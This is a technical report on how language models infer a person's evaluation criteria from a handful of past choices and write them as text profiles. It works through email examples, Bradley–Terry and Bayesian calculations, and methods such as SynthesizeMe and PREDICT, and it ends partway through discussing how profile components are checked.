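# Inferring a person's evaluation criteria from a few examples with a language model, and how reliable the resulting profiles are

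## What is being inferred, and from what?

A language model can write a description of a person's taste from a small number of that person's past choices. A developer gives the model those choices in a prompt and asks for a short summary of what the person likes and dislikes. A second model, or the same one in a separate call, then uses the summary to guess what the person would think of something new. The summary is usually based on little evidence. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), which describes such a system for chatbot users, reports that 5 to 15 comparisons per person are usually available.

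This report defines its terms here because papers use several of them loosely. A *criterion* is a property that makes an item better or worse to the user, such as brevity in an email. A *reference example* is an item, or a pair of items, that the user has already judged and that the model receives. Many reference examples are *preference pairs*, which consist of two items for the same request and a record of which one the user preferred. The *writer model* is the language model that infers the user's criteria from the reference examples and states them in a text called the *profile*. The *judge model* uses the profile to predict the user's choices between new items or to score the items. To test a profile, researchers keep some of the user's real choices, called *held-out choices*, away from the writer model. The *held-out accuracy* is the share of these choices that the judge model predicts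 correctly. Random guessing between two items gives an expected accuracy of 50%.

### Five choices between emails

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with emails, and each time gets two drafts and picks one. This is a realistic amount of data.

| Pair | Purpose of the email | Shorter draft | Longer draft | User's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move a meeting | 30 words, opens "Hi Dana" | 110 words, opens "Dear Ms Reyes" | Shorter |
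| 2 | Ask for a missing file | 25 words, opens "Hi Tom" | 100 words, opens "Dear Mr Hale" | Shorter |
| 3 | Thank a colleague | 20 words, opens "Thanks so much!" | 90 words, opens "I wish to express my gratitude" | Shorter |
| 4 | Decline an invitation | 35 words, opens "Hi both" | 120 words, opens "Dear Dr and Mrs Lund" | Shorter |
| 5 | Ask a landlord to return a deposit | 45 words, opens "Hi Marc" | 150 words, opens "Dear Mr Duval" | Longer |

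The user took the shorter draft in four pairs out of five. In every pair, though, the shorter draft is also the less formal one. A writer model could plausibly turn these choices into the following profile:

> Prefers short emails that get to the point. Dislikes long openings and padding. Accepts a longer message when something important is at stake.

The sixth pair is a request to a supplier for a price. Draft A has 35 words, opens with "Dear Mr Lindqvist" and closes with "Yours sincerely". Draft B has 120 words, opens with "Hey Jonas" and is chatty throughout. A judge model with the profile above should predict draft A, since the profile covers length but not tone. But a different profile, "Likes a relaxed, friendly tone. Accepts a formal message when something important is at stake", fits the first five choices just as well and would lead the judge to predict draft B. The first five choices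 therefore can't distinguish the two profiles, but if the sixth is a held-out choice, the user's actual pick will count for one profile and against the other.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as causal ambiguity, meaning that the label on a preference pair records which item won but not which qualities decided it or how much each one counted. Ryan and colleagues call recovering the reason "preference attribution" and list it with the shortage of data as one of the field's main difficulties.

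### A formula for a noisy choice

The deposit email raises a separate worry. Perhaps the user has a rule about important messages, or perhaps the user was just inconsistent that day. People who model choices usually allow for inconsistency with the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here a and b are two items for the same request, and r(a) and r(b) are scores for how much the user values each, which nobody observes directly. P is the probability that the user picks a, and exp is the exponential function. When the two scores are equal, P is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of a raises it to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every item for a given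 request would change no prediction.

In the email case, a gap of about 1.4 in favour of the shorter draft gives an 80% probability that the user picks it, or four picks in five on average. A user with a perfectly stable taste for short emails could therefore produce the table above, and the deposit email would need no explanation. The profile's last sentence, about important messages, is based on a single choice that may have been a slip.

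The formula also makes the confusion between length and tone precise. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats the ideal score as a weighted sum of an item's qualities. For the emails, r would be one weight times shortness plus another weight times informality. In all five pairs, the same draft is both shorter and more informal, so the choices give information only about the sum of the two weights. The probability that the user picks the short, formal draft in the sixth pair is 80% if the whole gap of 1.4 comes from shortness, and 20% if it all comes from informality. Both figures assume that the two drafts differ as much on each quality as the earlier ones did.

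A *reward model* is trained to score answers numerically according to human preferences, so it is an estimate of r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. Engineers add a small output layer that produces one number to a language model, then adjust the whole model until the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. They do this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the choice people made. Training on many people's pooled choices produces one r for everybody, whereas personalisation means estimating a different r for each user.

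*From Approximation to Emergence* acknowledges that the formula is appealing for its simple training objective but does not capture every source of variation in what people prefer. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) let the score depend on the user's intent as well as on the answer, because the better reply to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it. They cite figures in which human annotators agree on only about 65% of simple two-way comparisons, and attribute the disagreement partly to unstated context of this kind.

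A profile is one way to supply the missing context. Pitis and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error of a prediction made with inferred context. In the terms used here, the bound has two parts. The first is the error the judge model would make even with the correct profile, and the second is how much its verdict shifts when the inferred profile replaces the correct one. A wrong guess about the sixth email may therefore come from the judge model or the writer model, and we can't tell which from the wrong guess alone.

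### What profiles are for, and why they are texts

Developers use language models in place of human graders. They give a model instructions, a request and two answers, and ask which answer is better. If they add a user's profile to the prompt, they can ask which answer that user would prefer. Ryan and colleagues use their profiles this way, and also as extra input to a trained reward model. In recommendation, the judge model predicts ratings or ranks films, hotels and products. Writing help is a newer use. *PREFINE* (2025) revises story drafts using a simulated critic that stands in for the user and a scoring rubric written for that user.

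Aiming to infer a person's criteria doesn't strictly require describing them in text. Matrix factorisation, the standard tool in recommendation, represents each user and item as a vector, a list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers until combining each user's vector with each item's vector reproduces the known ratings. This works well when there are plenty of ratings, but people learn nothing from looking at their own vector and can change it only by rating many more items.

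In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) argued for replacing the vector with a short text. Users could read what the system assumes about them and correct it. They could describe a change in their tastes, or an aspiration that their past behaviour doesn't reflect, and they could take the text to another service. For any of this to work, the text has to stay short enough to check easily, which limits how much information it can hold. Portability also helps developers, because a profile written by one model can go straight into the prompt of another, including a commercial model that they can use only through its maker's interface and cannot retrain.

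### From film ratings to chatbot answers

Radlinski and colleagues presented a proposal with worked illustrations, not a finished system. In one illustration, a user likes *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Star Trek* and dislikes *The Hangover*, and the generated summary includes a dislike of romantic comedies. The user corrects it to say that the drunken antics in *The Hangover* were the problem and that refined romantic comedies are welcome. After the edit, the recommendations include *Roman Holiday*. As in the email problem, the film has several qualities, and the first summary gives the wrong one as the reason for the dislike.

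In 2023 Scott Sanner and colleagues had crowdworkers describe their own tastes, then gave these profiles to PaLM, a Google language model, to make recommendations. PaLM did about as well as a conventional method when little was known about each user. In two papers from February 2024, a model also wrote the profiles.

In *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation*, Dai, Zhou and Joachims (2024) studied 300 users of the film site MovieLens who had each rated exactly 150 films. They gave a model (Llama 2 13B in the main results) a sample of a user's ratings and asked it to explain the user's likes and dislikes in under 100 words without quoting film titles. In a separate call, the model saw only this profile and had to predict ratings for films left out of the sample, or say which of two left-out films the user had rated higher. For comparing pairs, the profile worked no worse overall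 than putting the rating history in the prompt. For predicting ratings, the raw history worked better when it was long. The language models beat matrix factorisation only when data were scarce. Matrix factorisation also improved greatly when it could learn from other users' ratings, which the language models could not use.

However, many of the paper's sample profiles quote film titles despite the instruction not to, so the judge model sees some of the raw examples. One profile, written from 30 ratings, contains no criterion. It opens with "You enjoy movies with high ratings", lists some films, and adds that the user dislikes movies with low ratings. A respectable accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence that the writer model has inferred why the user likes certain films.

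*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) uses richer material, written reviews of films and hotels. A review that praises the swimming pool, for example, gives a reason along with the rating. The system ranks features by how strongly and how often a user comments on them and picks the top five. A model condenses a sample of the user's reviews into a profile of at most 200 tokens (word fragments). The team then trained GPT-2, a small and by then old model, to predict ratings from the profile and the item's title. On a five-point scale, its typical error was 0.94 for films and 0.80 for hotels, compared with 0.925 and 0.79 for matrix factorisation.

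Using text made the recommendations slightly less accurate, but editing the profile visibly changed them. Ramos and colleagues took 200 users whose profiles expressed no view on some feature and had a model add a liking for it. More items with that feature then appeared in the top ten, in every sample they drew. Dislikes were harder to add. The average rating in their data was 4 out of 5, so most profiles contained only likes and GPT-2 had seen few dislikes in training. Two years later, *SteerEval* (2026) summarizes the work on such recommenders similarly: they are as accurate as existing systems and sometimes more so, but the main intended benefit is still that users can see and check what the system assumes.

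Work on judging took a parallel path. A forerunner, *Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), starts from two readers of stories generated from the same premise. Alice prefers the plot with the uplifting ending, and Bob the more complicated one. Its authors trained a model to score a new film plot as a given reviewer would, from three of that reviewer's past reviews. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.345, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4 reached 0.315, hardly better than the 0.301 that came from predicting the reviewer's own average every time. (The paper calls the bundle of past reviews a "profile", but no model writes one.)

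In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave a model a description of a real person, mostly demographic details and survey answers, and asked which of two chatbot responses that person had preferred. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average across four datasets, and 59% on the hardest. They attribute the errors more to the descriptions than to the model, because knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, tells you little about what they like to drink.

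Those descriptions were given in advance, whereas later work inferred them from choices. In July 2024, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write profiles from between 2 and 32 choices and gave them to a different, much smaller model. The smaller model's agreement with further choices rose from 53% with no profile to 76% with a profile based on 32 choices. However, the five "users" were invented and GPT-4 Turbo had also made their choices, so the profiles partly reflected its own tendencies. In 2025, Ryan and colleagues used a benchmark of 854 real users drawn from two public collections of chatbot comparisons, and kept 467 of them for the final test.

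## How much can a few examples settle?

A handful of choices usually fits several criteria at once, as the five email pairs fitted both brevity and informality. Criteria rarely overlap so completely in real data, so suppose instead that a writer model considers 41 criteria, one of which the user actually follows, and that each of the other 40 favors the same item as the true one in 80% of pairs. For now, assume also that the user always follows the true criterion, so a single choice that contradicts a criterion rules it out.

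A wrong criterion fits one random pair with probability 0.8, and all five of five random pairs with probability 0.8^5, or 0.33. About 13 of the 40 therefore still fit after five pairs. The table gives the expected number that still fit in this case and two others.

| Random pairs seen | Wrong criteria agree on 50% of pairs | On 80% | On 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 13 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 4 | 14 |
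| 20 | almost 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

If the wrong criteria agreed with the true one only by chance, about one would still fit after five pairs. Overlap between criteria makes the true one hard to identify, much more than the number of criteria does. Even if the wrong criteria agree with the true one on 80% of pairs, doubling the number of candidates requires only about three more pairs.

Predicting a user's choices is much easier than finding the reason for them. A writer model that picked at random among the 14 criteria left after five pairs would name the true one only 7% of the time. But the other 13 favor the same item as the true criterion in 80% of new pairs, so the profile's expected accuracy on held-out pairs would still be about 81%.

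### Noise and a starting assumption

People do slip. If a user follows the true criterion in 75% of choices, it fits five choices out of five only 24% of the time. A writer model that discarded every criterion with a counterexample would usually discard the right one. Bayes' rule weighs the criteria instead of eliminating them. For two criteria, A and B, it reads:

odds of A against B after the choices = odds before × (probability of the choices if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)

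Let A be "the user likes brevity" and B be "the user likes detail". With 75% reliability, a user who likes brevity picks the short draft 75% of the time, and one who likes detail picks it 25% of the time. Each short pick therefore multiplies the odds that the user likes brevity by 3, and each long pick divides them by 3. The email user made four short picks and one long one, so the odds are multiplied by 3^3, or 27.

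Now suppose the model starts at odds of 9 to 1 for detail. (This figure is invented, and how far real models lean would have to be measured.) After the five choices, the odds are 27 ÷ 9, or 3 to 1 for brevity, compared with 27 to 1 from an even start. If the user had instead picked three short drafts and two long ones, the odds would still be 3 to 1 for detail, even though the user chose the short draft more often.

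The predictions differ less than the odds do. The model that started with odds of 9 to 1 for detail gives a 63% chance that the next pick will be short, and the model that started with even odds gives a 73% chance. Both predict the short draft, so a test that counts only right and wrong guesses would score them the same.

More choices reduce the prior's influence. Eleven short picks and four long ones give a factor of 2,187, which takes the model from 9 to 1 for detail to 243 to 1 for brevity. But a model that had started at 9 to 1 for brevity would have reached 243 to 1 after the original five choices, ten fewer. A prior in the right direction can therefore help, so it isn't obvious that a model should have no prior.

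All this assumes that the two criteria disagree about each pair, as brevity and detail do. Brevity and informality favour the same draft in each of the five email pairs, so each pair has a factor of 1, and even a hundred such pairs would not change the odds between those two criteria.

The 40 rivals from the counting example each disagree with the true criterion on one pair in five, so 20 random pairs include about four that can distinguish a given rival from it. A user who is 75% reliable typically sides with the true criterion on three of those four and with the rival on one. That net of two answers makes a typical rival one-ninth as likely as the true criterion. If this held for every rival, the 40 together would still be more than four times as likely as the true criterion. Reaching odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the true criterion would take more than 50 random pairs, far more than the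 5 to 15 comparisons that Ryan and colleagues report as typical.

### Better examples

A developer who can choose which pairs the user sees needs far fewer of them. If the user never makes a mistake, after 17 random pairs fewer than one wrong criterion is expected to still fit the user's choices. If each pair instead splits the remaining criteria in half, six pairs are enough to identify one criterion out of 41. The sixth email pair, with a short formal draft and a long chatty one, is useful in this way. Such pairs are rare in ordinary logs because brevity and informality usually go together.

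How the examples were picked also matters. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Joshua Tenenbaum had eight people play a number game. They saw one or four numbers for which a hidden program returned "yes", and rated how likely it was to return "yes" for other numbers up to 100. After seeing only the number 16, people gave most numbers similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else, even though "even numbers" fits those examples equally well.

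Tenenbaum's explanation is the *size principle*. If someone draws n examples at random from the numbers that satisfy a hypothesis h, and |h| is how many such numbers there are, then

P(examples | h) = 1 / |h|^n

provided that all the examples satisfy h. Otherwise the probability is zero. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two, counting from 2. One example makes "powers of two" about 8 times as probable relative to "even numbers" as it was before, and four examples make it about 4,800 times as probable. Spencer, Perone and colleagues quote the intuition behind this from earlier work on word learning, where it goes by the name of a suspicious coincidence. If a new word meant any dog, it would be odd for the first four examples all to be Dalmatians.

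The principle works quickly only when one fitting hypothesis is much narrower than the rest. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit many intervals of nearly the same size, and people's ratings for other numbers fell off gradually. Tenenbaum reports that converging on one rule took about 50 examples in a related task with densely overlapping hypotheses, compared with three or four where the hypotheses were well separated. Correlated criteria resemble the intervals because several can fit the same few examples about equally well.

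In the email case, suppose a user has 100 sent emails. Fifty are short, and ten of those also end with a question. The user selects three as typical of what they like, and all three are short and end with a question. The size principle then favors "short and ends with a question" over "short" by a factor of (50 ÷ 10)^3, or 125. If the three emails had instead been drawn at random and the user had approved them, the factor would be 1, since both criteria predict approval. Preference pairs are closer to the random case, because the system supplies both drafts and the user only chooses between them.

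The evidence that people reason this way is broad but uneven. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) found that features shared by fewer objects count for more when people judge similarity. This held in nearly all of 37 datasets, but the strength of the effect varied widely and for no obvious reason. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people follow the size principle more often when they know the examples come from the category itself, though not consistently. Across five replications of a word-learning study, Lewis and Frank again found that learners generalised more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher had chosen the example, but the effect was smaller than in the original study.

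A developer should therefore ask users for typical examples, and tell the writer model that the users selected them. If the developer hasn't asked, it is safer not to assume that users chose their examples to be typical. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, when a person and a robot share a goal, a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for deliberate teaching always does worse than one that mistakes deliberate teaching for ordinary behaviour.

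Language models may also draw narrower conclusions than the examples justify. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, an OpenAI model, with 255 sets of examples. After a single example, the model mostly accepted only that number, whereas people generalised to nearby numbers and to multiples. By four examples, it was about as close to the Bayesian predictions as people were. The formula that best described its answers had no prior and used only the narrowest rule that fit the examples, instead of averaging over all the rules that fit. If a writer model did the same with emails, it would state one overly specific criterion without indicating that others also fit. Newer models may well behave differently, and results about numbers may not carry over to people's tastes.

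### Preferences cannot be read off behaviour alone

Every calculation so far assumes that users follow their criteria more often than not. Without that assumption, choosing short drafts is no longer evidence that a user prefers brevity. A user who likes brevity and follows that preference 75% of the time will choose the short draft 75% of the time. So will a user who likes detail but follows that preference only 25% of the time, and no number of choices can distinguish the two.

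Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because one can always define a planner that outputs π regardless of R.

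Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of values and planner. In any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation of the behaviour can be. In one, the person values nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the person is perfectly rational and whatever they do is exactly what they want. In a third, the person wants the opposite of everything they do and fails every time. Sensible explanations also have a mirror image of nearly the same length, with both the values and the planner reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones, since it would have to contain many details of human bias.

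They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't provide these. Humans evidently share many such assumptions, since we constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) shows that some of them can be built into a formal model. People wrote explanations of why a character had ended up at a particular restaurant, and a model that allowed for false beliefs and inconsistency over time agreed with them on the three leading types of explanation. A language model trained on human writing has plausibly picked up many of the same assumptions, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

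This result is less of a problem for predicting a person's choices than for serving that person well. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so the rival explanations differ only about what would be good for the person. A profile that got this backwards could still predict every held-out choice correctly. The error matters when an assistant has to do more than predict. If a user who likes detail keeps choosing short drafts out of haste, an assistant that writes ever shorter emails will be consistent with those choices but serve the user badly.

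Economists have encountered the same problem. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) discusses purchase data that fit two different populations. In one, everybody is rational, and half value one good highly relative to another while half value it little. In the other, everybody may have the same moderate preference, but half choose irrationally. We can't tell from the data which population is real, and a policy that suits the first could be wrong for the second.

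### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer a reward function from behaviour, and much of its theory concerns how wrong the assumptions about the chooser can be before the inference fails. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares an observer who assumes perfect rationality with one who assumes noisy choice, of which the Bradley–Terry formula is the two-item case. Any departure from perfect rationality can mislead the first observer. The second still infers suitable preferences under many departures from the noisy-choice model, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies exactly which ones.

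*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that, in this theory, an error of any size in the noise level is harmless. The same paper proves that the usual models lack this tolerance for a wrong discount rate (how much less the person values later rewards) or a wrong account of what actions lead to. These two errors matter when the person is planning a route but hardly matter when they are picking one of two finished emails. This is probably the best reason to think that ordinary assumptions are good enough for simple choices.

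However, this theory applies to observers who know the whole pattern of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly defines preferences as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of choices would be enough to recover them. With five choices, the result can depend on how much noise the model assumes. For example, suppose the model that starts at 9 to 1 for detail is given four short picks and one long one. If it assumes that users pick what they prefer 60% of the time, each of the three net short picks multiplies the odds for brevity by only 1.5, and the final odds still favour detail by 2.7 to 1. If it assumes 90%, they favour brevity by 81 to 1.

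### How the criteria combine

Even with the right criteria and a reasonable view of errors, a model must assume how the criteria combine into a verdict, usually as a weighted sum. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study what happens when this assumption is false. They assume only that a higher score on any criterion never makes the overall verdict worse.

Their first result concerns a broad family of formulas, including weighted sums, sums in which each criterion can have thresholds or diminishing returns, and versions with products of criteria. For some preferences, even the best formula in the family has an error above a fixed minimum, however much data is available. The reason is easiest to see with a plain weighted sum. Suppose a reader scores emails from 1 to 3 on clarity and warmth, and prefers clarity 2 with warmth 1 to clarity 1 with warmth 2. A weighted sum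 must then give clarity the larger weight, so it must also rank clarity 3 with warmth 2 above clarity 2 with warmth 3. But the reader might prefer the second of these, because they care more about warmth once an email is clear enough.

Kitch and Shah also prove that a wrong formula can put a constant share of all pairs in the wrong order. The proof covers the versions with thresholds and diminishing returns, but not the products. They also show that a weighted sum can reverse which criterion seems to matter more, even when the data contain no noise. To see how, consider a user who gives an email 1 if it is both short and friendly, and 0 otherwise. The data contain four emails that are both, four that are short but cold, and one that is friendly but long. The best-fitting weighted sum with no constant term gives shortness a weight of 0.17 and friendliness 0.67. The user requires both equally,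 but friendliness looks four times as important, only because of which emails happened to be in the sample.

These worst cases show that such preferences are possible, but not that people have them. To measure how much error the assumption causes in practice, Kitch and Shah built a method that can fit anything from a weighted sum to a fully flexible function, depending on what best predicts set-aside data. They tested it on four sets of about 200,000 to 370,000 Tripadvisor hotel reviews, with scores for six criteria such as service and location. Its error in predicting overall ratings was 8 to 12% lower than that of a weighted sum. Most of the error was noise that no function could remove, but the removable part fell by 54 to 69%. A much better account of what travellers value therefore improved predictions only slightly. In the flexible function, for instance, raising service from one star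 to two matters a lot, while raising it from four to five hardly matters.

That flexibility requires more data, because the method's guaranteed error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of ratings and d the number of criteria. With six criteria, halving the guaranteed error takes about 64 times as many ratings. In one simulation, the verdict depended only on the worse of two weighted scores. The weighted sum had 1.2 times the flexible method's error with 50 ratings and 13 times its error with 1,000. A model writing a profile from a dozen choices is at the low end of that range or below it, where the shortage of data matters more than using the wrong formula. A written profile can state a condition that weights can't, such as "friendly, but only if it's short", but the model would have to guess that condition from very little data.

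A test with language models also suggests that the design of the criteria matters more than the formula for combining them. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) examines rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade answers. When the criteria and the verdict on each one were held fixed, neither changing the weights nor grouping the criteria into a hierarchy gave a consistent improvement.

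## How does a language model turn examples into a profile?

A writer model must settle on some criteria even when several fit the user's choices equally well. Researchers have built procedures for this, ranging from a single prompt to training the writer model on the choices of a thousand people. The procedures differ mainly in how they try to catch a wrong explanation of the user's choices before it reaches the profile.

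### One prompt

In the simplest procedure, a model takes notes on the user. Ryan and colleagues include a version of this as a baseline, modelled on ChatGPT's memory feature. The model goes through the user's past interactions in order, writes one to five insights about the user from each, and adds them to a running list. For the email user, it might write "likes brief messages" after the first pair and "is on first-name terms with colleagues" after the second. No step compares the notes, so the list can contain duplicate or conflicting criteria.

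Pitis and colleagues show the model all the choices together. Their prompt contains the request, the preferred response and the rejected response for each choice, and it sets out four steps for the model to work through in one reply:

1. Group the choices that seem to reflect similar values, if there are enough of them.
2. Draft a profile based on the groups.
3. Criticise the draft. Look for missing or incorrect inferences, and check that the profile agrees with itself and with every choice.
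4. Rewrite the draft to fix these problems, and take out any exaggerated language.

Given the five email pairs, the model would probably put the first four in one group and the deposit email in another. Its draft might be "prefers short, casual emails". Step 3 should show that the deposit email contradicts this draft, and in step 4 the model would add an exception for important messages.

In their prompt, Pitis and colleagues told the model not to make assumptions that the choices don't support, and to bear in mind that the user may not have typical preferences. The second instruction could help a model with a strong starting assumption, like the one in the earlier calculation that began at odds of 9 to 1 for detail. But they also told the model to cover a broad range of preferences the user might have in future, and to extract as much relevant information as it can. Five emails can't support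 a profile that broad, so the model can't closely follow both the instructions to be thorough and the instruction to avoid unsupported assumptions.

More fundamentally, self-criticism can't determine whether the user prefers brevity or informality, because both fit all five choices equally well. Comparing the draft with the choices will only reveal a profile that contradicts them. And if the profile is required to fit every choice, the model will make up a rule for each of the user's mistakes.

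Models can write a plausible profile even from random choices. To create their invented users, Pitis and colleagues drew 20 sets of 20 preference pairs and picked the preferred response in each pair at random. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a profile from each set, using the same prompt. The results still read like descriptions of real people. One of the five profiles the team used describes somebody with "a methodical approach to receiving and processing information", who values knowledge and insight over creativity and personal anecdotes. The team only wanted a varied set of users and did not test for this effect, so their data don't show how often it happens with real users. They discarded four of the 20 profiles because GPT-4 Turbo's choices under them changed too often when the two responses swapped places. But that filter checks only whether a profile gives clear instructions, not whether it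 is accurate.

GPT-4 Turbo may not have invented everything in these profiles, because random choices do contain patterns. If a model considers 40 unrelated criteria, each favouring one of the two responses in every pair, there is a 57% chance that at least one agrees with 15 or more of 20 random choices. That criterion fits most of the examples but doesn't help predict the next choice. Detecting this requires testing the criterion on choices that the model did not use to come up with it.

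### Explanations that have to predict

SynthesizeMe, a system by Ryan and colleagues, adds such a check. It divides the user's reference examples into training pairs and validation pairs, both separate from the choices held out for the final test. Its core is a routine called "bootstrap". For each training pair, the model sees the request and the two responses but not the user's choice. It explains which response the user might prefer and why, and then makes a prediction. If the prediction matches the user's choice, the system keeps the explanation with the pair. Otherwise it discards the explanation.

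The full procedure uses this routine twice:

1. Run the routine 10 times on random subsets of the training pairs, with no information about the user. Use the explanations that survive each run to predict the validation choices, and keep the set that predicts best.
2. Give that set to the model, which writes a profile in a single call. (Ryan and colleagues call it a persona.)
3. Run the routine another 10 times with the profile in the prompt. Keep the set of examples that best predicts the validation choices.

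In symbols, step 1 selects

argmax over i = 1, …, 10 of Eval(Bootstrap(D_train, ∅)_i, D_val)

where D_train and D_val are the training and validation pairs, ∅ stands for the missing information about the user, and Eval is the accuracy on the validation pairs. Step 3 uses the same formula with the profile in place of ∅. The judge model finally receives both the profile and the examples from step 3, so a test of the whole system doesn't test the profile alone.

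Ryan and colleagues produced the final instructions for step 2 with MIPROv2, an optimiser that automatically rewrites instructions and looks for good sample profiles to include with them. They ran it on users from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people in many countries, and reused the result for users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The writer model's prompt therefore includes profiles of other people. These presumably show it what a useful profile looks like, but they could also lead it to include criteria that the new user doesn't have.

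Suppose the email user's first, second and fifth pairs are for training and the other two are for validation. For the request to move a meeting, the model might predict the shorter draft because a busy person wants only the new time, or because "Hi Dana" sounds warmer than "Dear Ms Reyes". Both explanations lead to the right prediction, so the system could keep either. Both also correctly predict the shorter draft for the validation pairs, the thank-you note and the declined invitation, so both get perfect validation scores. Because the system rewards explanations for correct predictions, it would reward the wrong one here as much as the right one.

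Validation guards better against accidental patterns, but it needs more choices than most users supply. If the explanations were no better than guesses, a single run would get both validation pairs right 25% of the time, and the best of 10 independent runs would do so 94% of the time. The chance that the best run gets every pair right falls to 48% with four validation pairs and about 1% with ten. The median Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark has only seven preference pairs, so a perfect validation score for one of these users may mean very little. Step 3 then selects on the same validation pairs a second time. The whole procedure would take about 100 model calls for the email user, compared with one for Pitis and colleagues' prompt.

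The routine's filter can also favour explanations that fit the model's prior. In step 1, the model has no information about the user, so its predictions reflect its prior about what people in general like. Suppose it predicts the longer draft 80% of the time and runs on all five email pairs. The explanation for each of the user's four short picks then has a 20% chance of passing the filter, and the explanation for the single long pick has an 80% chance. On average, 0.8 explanations of each kind pass, so the writer model receives evenly balanced evidence even though the user chose the shorter draft four times out of five. Validation can partly correct this, because a set of explanations that favours short drafts will usually predict better, but only if at least one of the 10 runs produces such a set.

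### Comparing the user's text with a new draft

Preference pairs from ordinary logs often vary in several ways at once, which is why validation could not separate brevity from informality. Other methods create their own comparisons. In *PREDICT* (2024), Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues observe that language models often infer preferences too generic to describe an individual. Their system has a language model carry out the user's task using the current profile, compares the result with what the user did, and revises the profile to account for the difference.

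Suppose the email user wrote the request to the supplier personally, in 35 words, starting with "Hi Jonas" and ending with "Cheers". If the current profile is "prefers short emails", the model might produce 35 words that begin "Dear Mr Lindqvist" and end "Yours sincerely". The two emails are equally long and differ mostly in tone, so the writer model can add informality to the profile and try again. If the new draft still differs from the user's email, the comparison may reveal another missing criterion.

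This works for the same reason the sixth email pair helped, where length and tone did not vary together in the usual way. Here the system creates such a pair itself whenever its draft satisfies the current profile but doesn't match the user's text.

But a single comparison can be misleading. If the user's email asks for a reply by Friday and the draft doesn't, the writer model might infer that the user likes to set deadlines. To catch mistakes like this, *PREDICT* breaks the profile into components and checks each one against each of the user's examples. A language model rates how well the example supports the component on a five-point scale, from "strongly contradicts" to "strongly confirms". The system then condenses the results into a final set of preferences, which it uses to do the task.

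Splitting the profile lets the system reject one false part and keep the rest. If the system tested "writes short, casual emails with a deadline" as a single statement, an email without a deadline could lead it to reject the useful parts about length and tone as well. Separate components are also easier to add, remove or change.

To see what the check can miss, consider three of the emails the user picked earlier. A model might judge them as follows.

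| Component | Moving a meeting | Thanking a colleague | Reclaiming a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps emails short | Strongly confirms | Strongly confirms | Strongly contradicts |
| Uses a casual tone | Strongly confirms | Strongly confirms | Strongly contradicts |
| Writes clearly | Somewhat confirms | Somewhat confirms | Somewhat confirms |
| Sets deadlines | Neutral | Neutral | Somewhat confirms |

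The check on earlier emails again gives brevity and informality the same verdicts, so it would accept either one even if the writer model had chosen wrongly. The comparison with a new draft can separate them. Although "writes clearly" does best on the check because no email contradicts it, we learn almost nothing about this user from it, since nearly everybody's emails would confirm it. In terms of Bayes' rule, a clear email is about as probable from a person who especially values clarity as from anybody else, so it barely changes the odds.

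The verdicts for deadlines raise a different problem, because we can't tell from them whether the user likes deadlines but rarely needs one, or whether the landlord's email just happened to mention a date. A filter strict enough to remove an accidental detail would also remove a genuine criterion that seldom applies.

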